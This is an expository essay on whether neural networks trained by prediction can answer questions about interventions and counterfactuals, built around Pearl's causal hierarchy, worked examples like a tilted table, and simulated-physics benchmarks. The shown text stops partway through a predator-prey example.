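# Can neural networks trained on correlations answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals? The theory and the tests in simulated physics

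## Three kinds of question and what a network is trained to do

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers until the program predicts its data well. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a program trained this way can answer questions about cause and effect. This matters in practice because a network that advises a doctor or steers a robot has to predict the results of actions, including ones absent from its training data.

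The doubt arises because a network trained to predict can use any regularity in the data, causal or not. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine with a built-in pressure gauge. The gauge reading is an excellent guide to the boiler pressure, but if someone breaks the gauge and forces it to zero, the pressure doesn't change. A program that had learned only to infer the pressure from the gauge would wrongly conclude that the pressure had fallen to zero.

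Much of the modern vocabulary comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels. An **association** is what you can infer about one thing from seeing another, in data that nobody has interfered with. It is written P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X, and an example is how likely a disease is given a symptom. An **intervention** sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and is written do(X = x). Asking whether aspirin will cure a headache is a question about an intervention. A **counterfactual** is what would have happened in a particular past episode if something had been different and everything unaffected by that change had stayed the same. Asking whether aspirin stopped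 yesterday's headache is a question about a counterfactual.

### The tilted table

In a simple example, an operator repeatedly pushes a ball across a table. On each run, the table is equally likely to be level (T = 0) or slope uphill (T = 1). The operator feels the slope and pushes harder against it, at speed V = 1 + T. The ball then rolls a distance D = 2 + 2V − 3T, so each extra unit of speed adds two units of distance and an uphill slope subtracts three. The operator records V and D but not T.

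| Table | Speed the operator chooses | Distance in the logbook | Distance if someone sets V = 1 | Distance if someone sets V = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (T = 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Sloping (T = 1) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The logbook contains only two kinds of entry, slow balls that rolled 4 and fast balls that rolled 3, so faster balls seem to roll less far. This is sound as an association, and anyone who sees the operator push a ball at speed 2 should predict a distance of 3.

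Now suppose an experimenter sets the speed to 2 on every run, whatever the slope. The ball rolls 6 in the half of the runs on a level table and 3 in the half on a sloping one, for an average of 4.5. Setting the speed to 1 gives an average of 2.5, so pushing harder makes the ball roll farther. The logbook shows the opposite pattern because the slope is a **confounder**, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Here the speed does affect the distance, but the confounder is strong enough to reverse the sign of the correlation.

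The counterfactual starts from a single entry, say V = 1 and D = 4. How far would the ball have rolled on that run if the operator had pushed it at speed 2? Only a level table produces this entry, and on a level table a ball pushed at speed 2 rolls 6. The average of 4.5 would be wrong because it includes sloping tables, which the entry rules out. According to Kaddour and colleagues, an intervention describes a whole population of runs, while a counterfactual describes an individual run.

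*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example with the same reversal. Doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated patients. Yet if doctors gave everyone the drug, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. This happens because the drug helps resistant patients, who received most of the prescriptions, and is fatal to the rest. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken the drug.

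### Structural causal models

The equations for V and D, together with the even chance of a slope, form a **structural causal model**, which has one equation for each variable, giving its value from its causes and hidden inputs. In the formal definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, a model also includes a probability distribution over the hidden inputs, which are the only source of randomness. The equations run from cause to effect, so changing V changes D, but moving the ball by hand doesn't change the speed of the push.

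One can answer all three kinds of question with such a model. For an association, one runs the equations unchanged and counts how often each outcome occurs. For an intervention, one replaces the equation for the variable being set with a constant. Under do(V = 2), the equation V = 1 + T becomes V = 2, and the equation for D stays the same. The slope can still shorten the roll but no longer affects the speed.

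Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction. One infers the hidden inputs from what happened (V = 1 and D = 4 imply T = 0), changes the variable (V = 2), and recomputes the rest using the inferred inputs (D = 2 + 4 − 0 = 6). If the evidence leaves several values of the hidden inputs possible, the answer is a probability distribution over outcomes. For example, if the experimenter had set the speed to 1 by hand and not measured the distance, the run would give no information about the slope, and the best answer for speed 2 would fall back to an even chance of 6 or 3.

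In this example, the slope is a confounder because it affects both speed and distance. It is also a **hidden disturbance**, an unobserved input to the system, such as friction, a current or a tilt, that a counterfactual holds fixed. If the operator chose speeds without regard to the slope, it would no longer be a confounder, and the logbook would show the correct averages of 2.5 and 4.5. The counterfactual for a slow ball that rolled 4 would still be 6, and finding it would still require working out the slope of that run. Removing confounders therefore lets observed averages answer questions about interventions, but not about counterfactuals.

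That second gap is sometimes only a difference in how certain the answer is. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) use a model in which X affects Y, both affect Z, and each variable has its own independent noise. After a run with X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, they consider Y = 3. Seeing Y = 3 in a fresh run would suggest a Z of about 4.5. Setting Y to 3 in a fresh run gives a Z of 3 on average, with a wide spread. If Y had been set to 3 in the original run, Z would have been exactly 3, because all the noise in that run can be calculated from the recorded values.

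The same paper formalises another reading of "had it been different", called a *backtracking* counterfactual. It keeps every equation and changes the hidden inputs, whereas the standard reading replaces one equation and keeps the hidden inputs. On the tilted table, the operator pushes at speed 2 only when the table slopes. Under backtracking, if the speed had been 2, the table must have been sloping, and the ball would have rolled 3. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that psychologists have found that people switch between the two readings depending on context. Tests that alter a simulated scene and keep its hidden properties use the standard reading.

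Whether anyone can work out these answers without knowing the equations depends on **identification**. A question is identified when unlimited data and the stated assumptions would allow only one answer. More data makes an estimate more precise, but it can't settle a question if two models are consistent with all the data and still give different answers.

### Training by prediction error

Training a network involves no causal equations. The network receives an input and produces a prediction, and a *loss function* turns the error into a single number. Gradient descent then calculates how the loss would change with each adjustable number, or *parameter*, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) describes how this works in large language models. The training procedure hides a token (a word or a piece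 of one), and the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the hidden token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, meant adjusting 175 billion parameters in this way.

For physical scenes, the target is a later position or video frame, and the loss is often the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. A network that predicts the next state of an environment, often given an action, is called a **world model**.

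A network trained on the operator's logbook to predict distance from speed will learn to output 4 for speed 1 and 3 for speed 2. Its loss is then zero, so further training on the same entries won't change its predictions. These predictions work well for a spectator, but they would give an experimenter about to set the speed by hand the wrong average distance, and even the wrong direction of effect.

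### Three meanings of "trained on correlations"

Saying that this network failed because it was "trained on correlations" is ambiguous. The phrase can refer to the training objective, the source of the data, or the function that the network ends up computing. People arguing about neural networks and causation often switch between these meanings.

The loss measures only fit to the data, and in that sense almost every network is "trained on correlations". But the same objective gives a different result on different data. Suppose the experimenter chooses each speed by tossing a coin, films the runs, and trains the same network on the films with the same squared-error loss. The prediction with the lowest loss is now the average distance at each speed, which is 2.5 for speed 1 and 4.5 for speed 2. Those are the correct answers about interventions. The network reached them by fitting a correlation,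 which was causal because the experimenter chose the speeds at random.

**Observational data** are records of a system that nobody has interfered with. **Passive data** are data that the learner did not produce by its own actions, though they may record other people's interventions. The operator's logbook is both passive and observational. The film of the coin-toss runs is passive for the network that watches it, but it is not observational. Pearl uses "passive observations" to mean records without interventions, as do Bareinboim and colleagues, which encourages confusion between the two terms.

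Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, distinguish learning passively from learning from observational data. They point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper, and that the text language models learn from is full of experiments, repairs and debugging sessions with their outcomes. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, find interventions even in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice drinks from a bottle, shrinks, and then reasons about what eating the cake might do.

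Recorded interventions are not enough on their own, because the record must also contain some clue about who or what set the speed. If half the entries in a logbook came from the operator and half from the coin-toss experiment, with no note of which was which, the network would predict 3.75 for speed 2, which is wrong for both a spectator and an experimenter.

The remaining meaning concerns what the network has learned. Suppose the logbook did include the slope. The entries would still be of only two kinds, and at least three rules would fit them perfectly: D = 5 − V, D = 4 − T, and the true rule D = 2 + 2V − 3T. For a fast ball on a level table, the three rules give 3, 4 and 6. No entry shows a fast ball on a level table, so all three have the same training loss. This is a failure of **coverage**, meaning that the training data contain no examples of the combination of values being tested.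 Which rule a network learns then depends on its design and the course of training, and researchers have to find out by testing it on new cases or examining its internals.

Pearl's claim that deep learning stays at the level of association, whatever its objective function, is ultimately about this learned function. Pietsch, however, argues that language models pick up causal structure by comparing very many contexts that differ in a few words, much as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time. Butkus and Kriegeskorte report that a network trained only to predict the next token learned to answer counterfactual questions in an artificial setting.

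### Why the tests use simulated physics

Grading an answer to a counterfactual question requires knowing the right answer, and usually nobody does. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of patients who died untreated, because no conceivable experiment can bring them back and give them the drug. But they note that where the mechanisms are known, as in Newtonian physics, one can simulate them and work out any causal fact.

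A simulator can run a scene, return to the start with every mass and friction coefficient unchanged, move one block, and run again. The second run is the true counterfactual. *CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) contains about 300,000 such pairs of runs, showing block towers, bouncing balls and collisions. Each object has a mass of 1 or 10 and a friction coefficient of 0.5 or 1, and in the tower scenes the direction of gravity also varies. A single image is not enough to work out any of these values. At test time the network receives the original run and the altered starting image, and must predict where the objects go. Baradel and colleagues made sure that in every set-up at least two choices of the hidden values lead to clearly different motion, so a network cannot consistently do well if it ignores the original run. They call the hidden values "confounders". In the terms used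 for the tilted table, they are hidden disturbances, since a cube's mass affects how the tower falls but need not affect where the cube started.

A simulator always produces an answer, but the original run may not contain enough information to find it. For example, a tower that stands still may reveal little about the masses of its blocks, which can determine how an altered tower collapses. In *Filtered-CoPhy*, Janny, Baradel and colleagues (2022) therefore kept only scenes that pass an identification test, which requires that no two sets of hidden values produce the same original run but different altered runs.

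Other tests put their questions in words. In CLEVRER, for example, networks choose among written answers about videos of colliding objects. Either kind of test can be unfair even when the true answer is known. One problem is **answer leakage**, where a network can find the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure, such as through a pattern in the wording of the options. The other is **distribution shift**, a difference between the situations a network was trained on and those it is tested on. A network that has seen only four-block towers may fail when someone removes a block, but it might do just as badly at predicting what an ordinary three-block tower will do, with no counterfactual involved.

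## The argument that prediction alone cannot reach cause and effect

A network trained on the operator's logbook gives an experimenter the wrong answer. In 2018 Pearl made a much broader claim, that no system trained only to fit observations can answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals, however much data it has. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Associations alone cannot settle questions about interventions, and experiments alone cannot settle questions about counterfactuals.
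2. Deep learning adjusts a network to optimise some property of its training data.
3. The training data are observations, and nothing in the training refers to the world outside them.
4. Deep networks therefore stay at the level of association.

To show that associations are not enough, Pearl considers a business that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. Its sales records may include earlier price rises, but customers may react differently this time unless market conditions are exactly the same. Experiments are also limited because nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same patients without the drug to see how they would have done.

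The premise about optimisation answers an objection Pearl had often heard from some researchers, that deep learning differs from ordinary curve-fitting because it tries to avoid overfitting (matching the quirks of the training data at the expense of new cases). Pearl replied that "the nature of our objective function does not matter". Even if a network predicts new observations well, it has learned only what observations contain.

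*The Book of Why*, which Pearl wrote with Dana Mackenzie in the same year, makes the argument more carefully. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) quotes its claim that deep-learning systems will never answer questions about interventions if they use only observational data and have no causal model. Other writers are blunter. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) states that supervised and unsupervised machine learning can answer only questions about associations. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states that "the inability to distinguish correlation from causation" separates modern AI from genuine intelligence.

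### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues turned the first premise into a theorem. It compares a structural causal model of how some system really works with every other structural causal model that has the same observed variables, even if the equations and hidden inputs differ. For the true model, a level of the hierarchy *collapses* to a lower one if every model that matches it on everything at the lower level also matches it on everything at the higher level. If interventions collapsed to associations, anyone who knew all the correlations in the system could work out the effect of every action.

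The **Causal Hierarchy Theorem** states that the levels almost never collapse across the range of possible true models. It covers systems without causal loops that have finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. A finite list of numbers fixes such a model's answers at all three levels, so each model can be treated as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points where any collapse occurs have a total volume of zero (Lebesgue measure zero), so a model picked at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

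The word "almost" is needed only for the gap between interventions and counterfactuals. Interventions never collapse to associations, whatever the true model. The proof constructs a rival model that produces the same observations as the true one but has different causal effects. If some variables in the true model affect others, the rival has a single hidden input that sets all of them directly, so none affects any other. If no variable in the true model affects another, the rival contains an effect that does not show up in the observations.

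In special cases, the results of interventions are enough to answer counterfactual questions. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a fair coin that sets X, with Y always copying X. Experiments show that Y always takes the value the experimenter gives X, so they also determine what Y would have been in any individual case if X had been different.

A failure to collapse means that at least one higher-level question remains unanswered. Others may still be answerable, and assumptions about the system can make more of them so. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result.

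### From association to intervention

The tilted table has a rival model of this kind. Suppose the operator chooses speeds as before, but the ball rolls D = 5 − V instead of D = 2 + 2V − 3T. The slope then has no direct effect on the ball, and pushing harder makes it roll less far. The logbook would be the same under either equation. But if an experimenter set the speed to 2, the ball would roll 3 every time under the rival equation, whereas it would roll 4.5 on average under the true one.

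In another rival model, D = 4 − T, the slope determines the distance and the speed has no effect. The proof constructs this sort of model, in which one hidden input determines every variable.

| Law for the distance | Slow balls in the logbook | Fast balls in the logbook | Average if someone sets V = 1 | Average if someone sets V = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 2 + 2V − 3T (true) | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
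| D = 5 − V | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D = 4 − T | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

All three laws have the form D = 5 − V + k(V − 1 − T), where k is 3 for the true law, 0 for D = 5 − V and 1 for D = 4 − T. In every logbook entry V equals 1 + T, so the term in parentheses is zero and k has no effect on D. When someone sets the speed to 2, that term is 1 on a level table and 0 on a sloping one, and the average distance becomes 3 + k/2. Since k could be any number, the logbook is compatible with any average distance, no matter how many entries it has.

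### From intervention to counterfactual

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper about predicting what other actions would have done in physical scenes, gives a short example of the gap above. A hidden input, U, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One action, a, produces the outcome Y(a) = U. The alternative action, a′, has two possible mechanisms, Y(a′) = U and Y(a′) = 1 − U.

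Under both mechanisms, either action produces outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no experiment can distinguish them, even with a million trials of each action. But the two mechanisms imply different counterfactual outcomes in almost every individual case. Suppose that action a produced 0.9 on a particular run. If the experimenter had chosen a′ instead, the outcome would have been 0.9 under the first mechanism and 0.1 under the second.

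A cautious forecaster who can't tell which mechanism is real would guess halfway between U and 1 − U, which is always 0.5. The average squared error of that guess is 1/12, the same as for someone who never saw how the run turned out, so seeing the outcome doesn't help without some knowledge of the mechanism. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that the worst-case error stays above a fixed positive amount even for someone who knows the results of all possible experiments exactly.

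A more sophisticated network has the same problem. A *generative model* turns random noise into realistic outcomes. We could find the noise value that produces an observed outcome and reuse it with the other action, but different networks can then give different answers. One network can turn the noise value 0.9 into the outcome 0.9 under both actions, while another turns it into 0.9 under a and 0.1 under a′. Both generate perfectly realistic outcomes for each action, so training on ordinary records gives no reason to prefer one.

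In a medical version from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of the patients who receive a treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't, so a randomised trial finds no average effect. The treatment may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died without it in the first case but survived without it in the second. The trial result is the same in both cases, so a court couldn't use it to decide whether the treatment caused the death.

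The same gap appears with the tilted table if we have only the film of the coin-toss runs. At speed 1 the balls roll 4 or 1, equally often, and at speed 2 they roll 6 or 3. The film doesn't show whether a ball that rolled 4 at speed 1 would have rolled 6 or 3 at speed 2.

Adding the operator's logbook makes it possible to match each run's result at one speed with its result at the other. The operator pushes at speed 1 on half the runs, and the ball always rolls 4. The film shows that only half of all runs would give 4 at speed 1, so these must be the same runs. On all the others, the operator pushes at speed 2 and the ball rolls 3, so the runs that give 4 at speed 1 are the ones that would give 6 at speed 2. The tilted table is therefore one of the theorem's exceptions, in which interventional data, including the results of leaving the system alone, are enough to answer counterfactual questions.

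Small errors can remove this exception yet leave the answer nearly settled. If the operator misjudged the slope on one run in a hundred, the two records would no longer fix the answer exactly, but they would still imply that a slow ball that rolled 4 had a chance of about 99% or more of rolling 6 at the higher speed. The theorem concerns only whether the answer is settled exactly, so a question that fails this test may be almost settled or completely open.

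### Networks that could represent the true model

Xia and colleagues show that a neural network won't necessarily learn the true causal model, even if it is large enough to approximate any function. They define a *neural causal model* as a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks and whose hidden inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. They prove that for any structural causal model with finitely many possible values and no loops, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three levels.

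However, other neural causal models fit the same observations and give different answers about interventions. Xia and colleagues prove that the hierarchy theorem also applies to neural causal models. For all true models except a set of measure zero, a neural causal model can match the truth perfectly at one level and still be wrong at a higher one. On the tilted table, one network could compute 2 + 2V − 3T and another 5 − V, and both would reproduce the logbook perfectly. A larger network doesn't solve this, because a network that can represent the right law can also represent the wrong ones.

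Their remedy is to build a diagram of which variables can affect which into the network before training. The diagram must come from something other than the observations. Pearl (2022) similarly distinguishes identification from *estimation*, which means calculating the answer once the question is identified. He considers machine learning excellent at estimation and "almost helpless" at identification.

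### Whether data can confirm the missing assumptions

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that there is a limit to how far any necessary extra assumptions can be checked against data. Its version of the theorem uses topology, the mathematics of nearness, in place of volume. Models count as near each other when they give similar probabilities. The models in which interventional probabilities determine counterfactual ones form a *meagre* set, which is a union of countably many sets, each so thin that every region of the space contains a smaller region free of it.

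This matters because finite data can never distinguish a model from others that are close enough to it. A statistical test can confirm a hypothesis only if the hypothesis also holds for all models sufficiently near the true one, and a meagre set never contains all the models near any of its members. Ibeling and Icard conclude that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to justify inferences from experiments to counterfactuals in general. The result holds even if we know the order in which the variables take their values, and it extends to systems with infinitely many variables.

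An assumption that statistics cannot verify may still be true, and there may be good reasons to believe it. Ibeling and Icard compare their result to the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method works well without assumptions about the data. Despite those theorems, machine learning works where its assumptions hold.

In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) measures the missing information as the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that could produce the higher-level answers when given the lower-level ones.

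One of Emadi's examples works like a panel of switches. A coin toss turns a master switch on or off, and in normal operation every other switch matches it. Ten of the others are in group A and ten in group B. Any of the 100 possible links from A to B may exist, and a B switch is on only if the master and all the A switches linked to it are on. Whatever the links, an observer sees all the switches on half the time and all of them off the other half. But if someone forces one A switch off, the B switches linked to it stay off too, while the other B switches are still on half the time.

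There are 2^100 possible patterns of links, or about 10^30, and they all produce identical observations. If the pattern is random, a learner that only observes has at most a 1 in 2^100 chance of getting every answer about interventions right, though tossing a coin for each link would still get about half of them right. Ten experiments, one for each A switch, reveal the whole pattern. As switches are added, the missing information grows with the square of their number, while a short description of fixed length still covers everything an observer could see. Emadi also constructs systems in which the gap between interventions and counterfactuals grows just as fast, and even a complete set of experiments doesn't close it.

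These are worst cases, built to hide as much as possible from an observer. They show that an observer can be missing far more than the one number k on the tilted table, but they don't show how much is missing in ordinary physical systems.

### From "not determined" to "wrong"

None of these results implies that a particular network will answer a particular question incorrectly. The hierarchy theorem says that for any method of answering causal questions from observations, some possible world fits the observations but makes the method's answer wrong. No such method is therefore guaranteed to be right, but one could still be right in the actual world. Gendron and colleagues' claim that ordinary machine learning can answer only questions about associations would require every method to be wrong in the actual world.

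A network trained on the coin-toss film gets the average effect of each speed right. But the recorded speeds and distances also fit a world in which a hidden factor sets both, and changing the speed by hand would not change the distance. Only the information that a coin set the speeds rules this out, and the network doesn't have it. The theorem therefore applies to the film as well as the logbook, even though the network is wrong only about the logbook.

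The network's failure on the logbook has a more specific cause, which is that speed is its only input. A spectator's question and an experimenter's question about speed 2 are therefore the same input, and the network gives them the same answer. We can predict the error because the training fixes that answer and a confounder makes it wrong. In the example with U, we can similarly predict that a network that receives only the chosen action and minimises squared error will output 0.5 for every run, because it has no information about what happened in any of them.

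In other cases, training does not determine the answer. If the logbook included the slope, all three laws in the table would fit it, and a network might learn the true one. Which law it learns depends on details of the network and its training that are outside the theorem. A preference for simple rules would not necessarily help, because D = 5 − V is simpler than the true law.

Estimating how likely a network is to be right requires a further assumption about which worlds are likely. Emadi's figure of 1 in 2^100 assumes that every pattern of links is equally likely, in which case nothing a network learned from other panels would help. Physical scenes are different because the same few laws apply in all of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether what networks learn in training matches those laws.

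Butkus and Kriegeskorte accept what the causal hierarchy implies about data but reject the claim that networks trained on prediction cannot get beyond associations. They also dispute the premise that the training data are always observational, and Pearl has partly changed his position on that point.

### Pearl's later views on language models

In September 2023, Mackenzie asked Pearl about ChatGPT and GPT-4 (*Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, 2023). Pearl said that the language models had made him reconsider the proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions. He had not considered that training text might itself contain causal information, which a program could cite without access to the underlying data. The restrictions of the hierarchy "do not hold anymore because the data is text", he said, since text can include information about interventions and counterfactuals.

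Pearl tested ChatGPT on an example from *The Book of Why*. A captain signals to two soldiers, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held fire. ChatGPT first remarked on the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it gave an answer that Pearl graded A+. It said that the second soldier's shot would still have killed the prisoner, and it correctly called this a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

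Pearl still denied that the ChatGPT of 2023 had a causal model, and predicted that it would need prompting from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure. He described no systematic test of this judgement. He also said that a deep-learning system trained on data from real firing squads, with no text about causes, could not understand the question. His original argument therefore still applied to systems trained only on raw observations.

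In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. They conjecture that when these models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal facts stated in their training text. If so, the models have learned correlations between statements about causes. They could still answer many causal questions correctly, but they should struggle with causal systems that no text describes.

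Pearl made a smaller concession about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. He placed such programs at "level one and three-fourths" because they collect data on their own interventions. A chess program can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but Pearl said it cannot infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or about the combined effect of two actions it has tried only separately. This is too strong as a description of what chess programs do, since their networks routinely evaluate moves and positions they have never encountered. But without further assumptions, nothing guarantees that those evaluations are right.

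In January 2026, Pearl discussed language models with the podcaster Sam Harris in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. According to StationLM's transcript, Pearl said that more data and computing power would not get these systems past the mathematical limits, and that they summarise models of the world that people have already written down. On medical treatment, for example, they learn from what doctors have written about hospital data. Harris asked whether one could add the hospital data too. Pearl answered that the old limit would then apply, because correlations in the raw records would not show what causes what.

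## When the argument does not apply

The hierarchy theorem describes what we can learn from observations when we assume nothing else about a system. With further assumptions, a network trained only to predict can be right about interventions, and sometimes about counterfactuals too. These assumptions may be about where the data came from, which variables affect which, or how much of the system the network's data cover.

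### Recorded interventions

In the simplest case, the data already include interventions, as in the film of the coin-toss runs. A network can then learn the effect of speed by prediction alone, as long as nothing affecting the distance also influenced the choice of speed and later runs come from the same mix of tables.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives a medical example in which a network's recommendation depends on how the treatments in its training data were assigned. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 for the youngest to 1 for the oldest. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover on treatment 0 if their number is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if it is below a slightly lower limit, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do.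 Yet if every patient received treatment 0, 40% would recover, against 30% if every patient received treatment 1. A network trained on the clinic's records would therefore recommend treatment 1, the worse option, but the same network trained on records from a randomised trial would recommend treatment 0.

### A known causal diagram

Without a trial, a causal diagram can sometimes fill the gap. The diagram shows which variables directly affect which, and which pairs share a hidden cause. If it shows that a recorded variable Z accounts for every common cause of X and Y, and X does not affect Z, then

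P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z.

To apply this formula, called the *back-door* formula, one predicts Y for each value of Z, then averages the predictions, weighting each by how common that value of Z is in the whole population. Every term on the right-hand side is an association, so a network can learn it from observational data. Xia and colleagues note that deep learning has been very successful at estimating effects of this kind.

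A diagram can help even if nobody recorded the confounder. For example, the operator of the tilted table might use a launcher, setting its dial to 1 on level tables and 2 on sloping ones. The launcher fires at the speed on the dial, except in a random tenth of runs, when it fires at the other speed. The logbook records the dial, the launch speed and the distance, but not the slope. With the dial at 1, balls roll 4 when launched at speed 1 and 6 at speed 2. With the dial at 2, they roll 1 and 3. The two settings are equally common, so launching every ball at speed 2 would give an average distance of 4.5, and at speed 1 the average would be 2.5. Fixing the dial at 2 on every run would give an average of 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 4.3.

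This *front-door* calculation depends on two assumptions from the diagram. The dial must affect the roll only through the launch speed, and the misfires must be unrelated to the slope. For harder cases, Pearl's *do-calculus* gives general rules for working out whether a diagram makes a question identifiable. Xia and colleagues built a procedure that decides this by training neural networks and, if the question is identifiable, estimates the effect.

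Observational data generally don't determine a unique diagram, so Park and Lee study what an agent can do when it knows only the set of diagrams that fit the data. Their algorithm finds the interventions that could be the best choice under at least one of those diagrams, so the agent can skip the others. Even partial knowledge of the diagram can therefore reduce the number of experiments needed, though it may not eliminate them.

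### When the slope is visible

If the operator measures the tilted table's slope with a spirit level and records it in the logbook, speed and distance no longer have a hidden common cause. The back-door formula still cannot give the effect of speed, because it needs the distance at each speed on each kind of table, and the operator has never pushed a ball at speed 2 on a level table or at speed 1 on a sloping one.

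| Speed and table | In the operator's logbook? | True distance | Distance if D = 5 − V | Distance if D = 4 − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 1, level | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| V = 2, level | No | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| V = 1, sloping | No | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| V = 2, sloping | Yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Seeing the slope has removed the confounding but not the gap in coverage, and all three laws still fit the logbook.

If the operator varies the speed freely, all four rows appear in the logbook and only the true law fits. The operator does not have to choose speeds at random. Suppose the operator keeps the old habit on 95% of runs and does the opposite on the rest. Fast balls then roll 3.15 on average and slow ones 3.85, so higher speed still seems to shorten the roll if slope is ignored. A network that receives both speed and slope will learn the four correct distances, and averaging them over the two kinds of table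 gives 4.5 for speed 2 and 2.5 for speed 1.

The clinic has the same problem as the original logbook. Adding everyone's age to the records would not show what treatment 0 does for younger patients, because none of them received it. Their recovery rate on treatment 0 could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall recovery rate if everyone received it could be anything from 0 to 80%.

With only four combinations, full coverage is easy to define. Real speeds and positions vary continuously, so no dataset contains every value. A network has to interpolate between its examples, which works if the law is smooth and the examples are close enough together.

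### Physical laws as causal models

Physical scenes can meet a stronger condition that makes counterfactuals answerable too. Let s be the full state of a scene, including every position, velocity, mass, friction coefficient and tilt. If the motion is not random, a fixed law f determines each state from the one before, so s(t+1) = f(s(t)). Moving a block before the run starts changes s(0) but not f.

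The argument does not apply when a scene has no hidden inputs to infer from the original run and no unseen cause affects both its starting state and its outcome. Asking what would have happened if a block had started ten centimetres to the left is then the same as asking what happens in any scene that starts that way. Associations, interventions on the start and counterfactuals about the start all have the same answer, and a network that predicts accurately from the altered state will give that answer.

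If a system always gives the same output for the same input, one can find the counterfactual output for a different input by running the system on it. Beckers (2025) describes this principle as common ground in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. People disagree about what to do when the output is partly random, as it usually is when a language model writes text. Beckers argues for running the model again on the new input, while two other research groups hold the sampling noise fixed in a way that favours outputs close to the original. The same choice arises in a simulator with random forces. One can treat the sequence of random numbers as a hidden input and replay it, which gives one counterfactual outcome, or draw new numbers, which gives a range.

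In practice, networks rarely receive the whole state as input. A single image doesn't show velocities, although two successive frames can. In CoPhy, a network must also infer the masses from the original run, and can then use them as known inputs.

The situation is worse if the hidden property also influenced the starting arrangement. Suppose whoever built the training scenes always put heavy blocks at the bottom. A network could learn to treat any block at the top as light, and would make wrong predictions when someone moved a heavy one there. Predicting later frames from earlier ones doesn't prevent this. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) points out that if one event comes before another, the first may have caused the second or both may have a common cause.

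### Holding a variable in place

Changing the starting state is the easiest intervention to predict because the law stays the same. Other interventions, such as holding a block still with a clamp, override part of the law while the scene is running. Mooij and colleagues show how to represent these with differential equations, which give each variable's rate of change from the current values of the variables that affect it. They hold a variable fixed by setting its starting value to the chosen value, replacing its equation with a rate of change of zero, and leaving the other equations unchanged.

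One example is a row of masses joined by springs, with friction. Holding a mass in place fixes its position and sets its momentum to zero, so position and momentum count as a single variable for the intervention. The free masses then vibrate for a while and settle into new resting positions.

A network that predicts motion in short steps can imitate holding a mass in place if one resets the mass to its fixed position and zero momentum after each step, before the network predicts the next. The steps must be short enough that the reset matters more than the drift between resets, and the training data must cover the unusual states that result. The method doesn't work for a network that predicts the final frame directly from the first, because there is no intermediate state to reset.

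Data on final states alone can also leave out causal information. Mooij and colleagues show that the equations for a system's resting state don't predict interventions unless each equation is labelled with the variable it governs. To see why, take two species whose numbers, x and y, settle where x + y = 3 and y − x = 1, which means x = 1 and y = 2. There are at least two ways this could happen:

- Species x is the prey. Its growth rate is 3 − x − y, and the predators grow at the rate 1 + x − y.
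- Species x is the predator. Its growth rate is y − x − 1, and the prey grow at the rate 3 − x − y.

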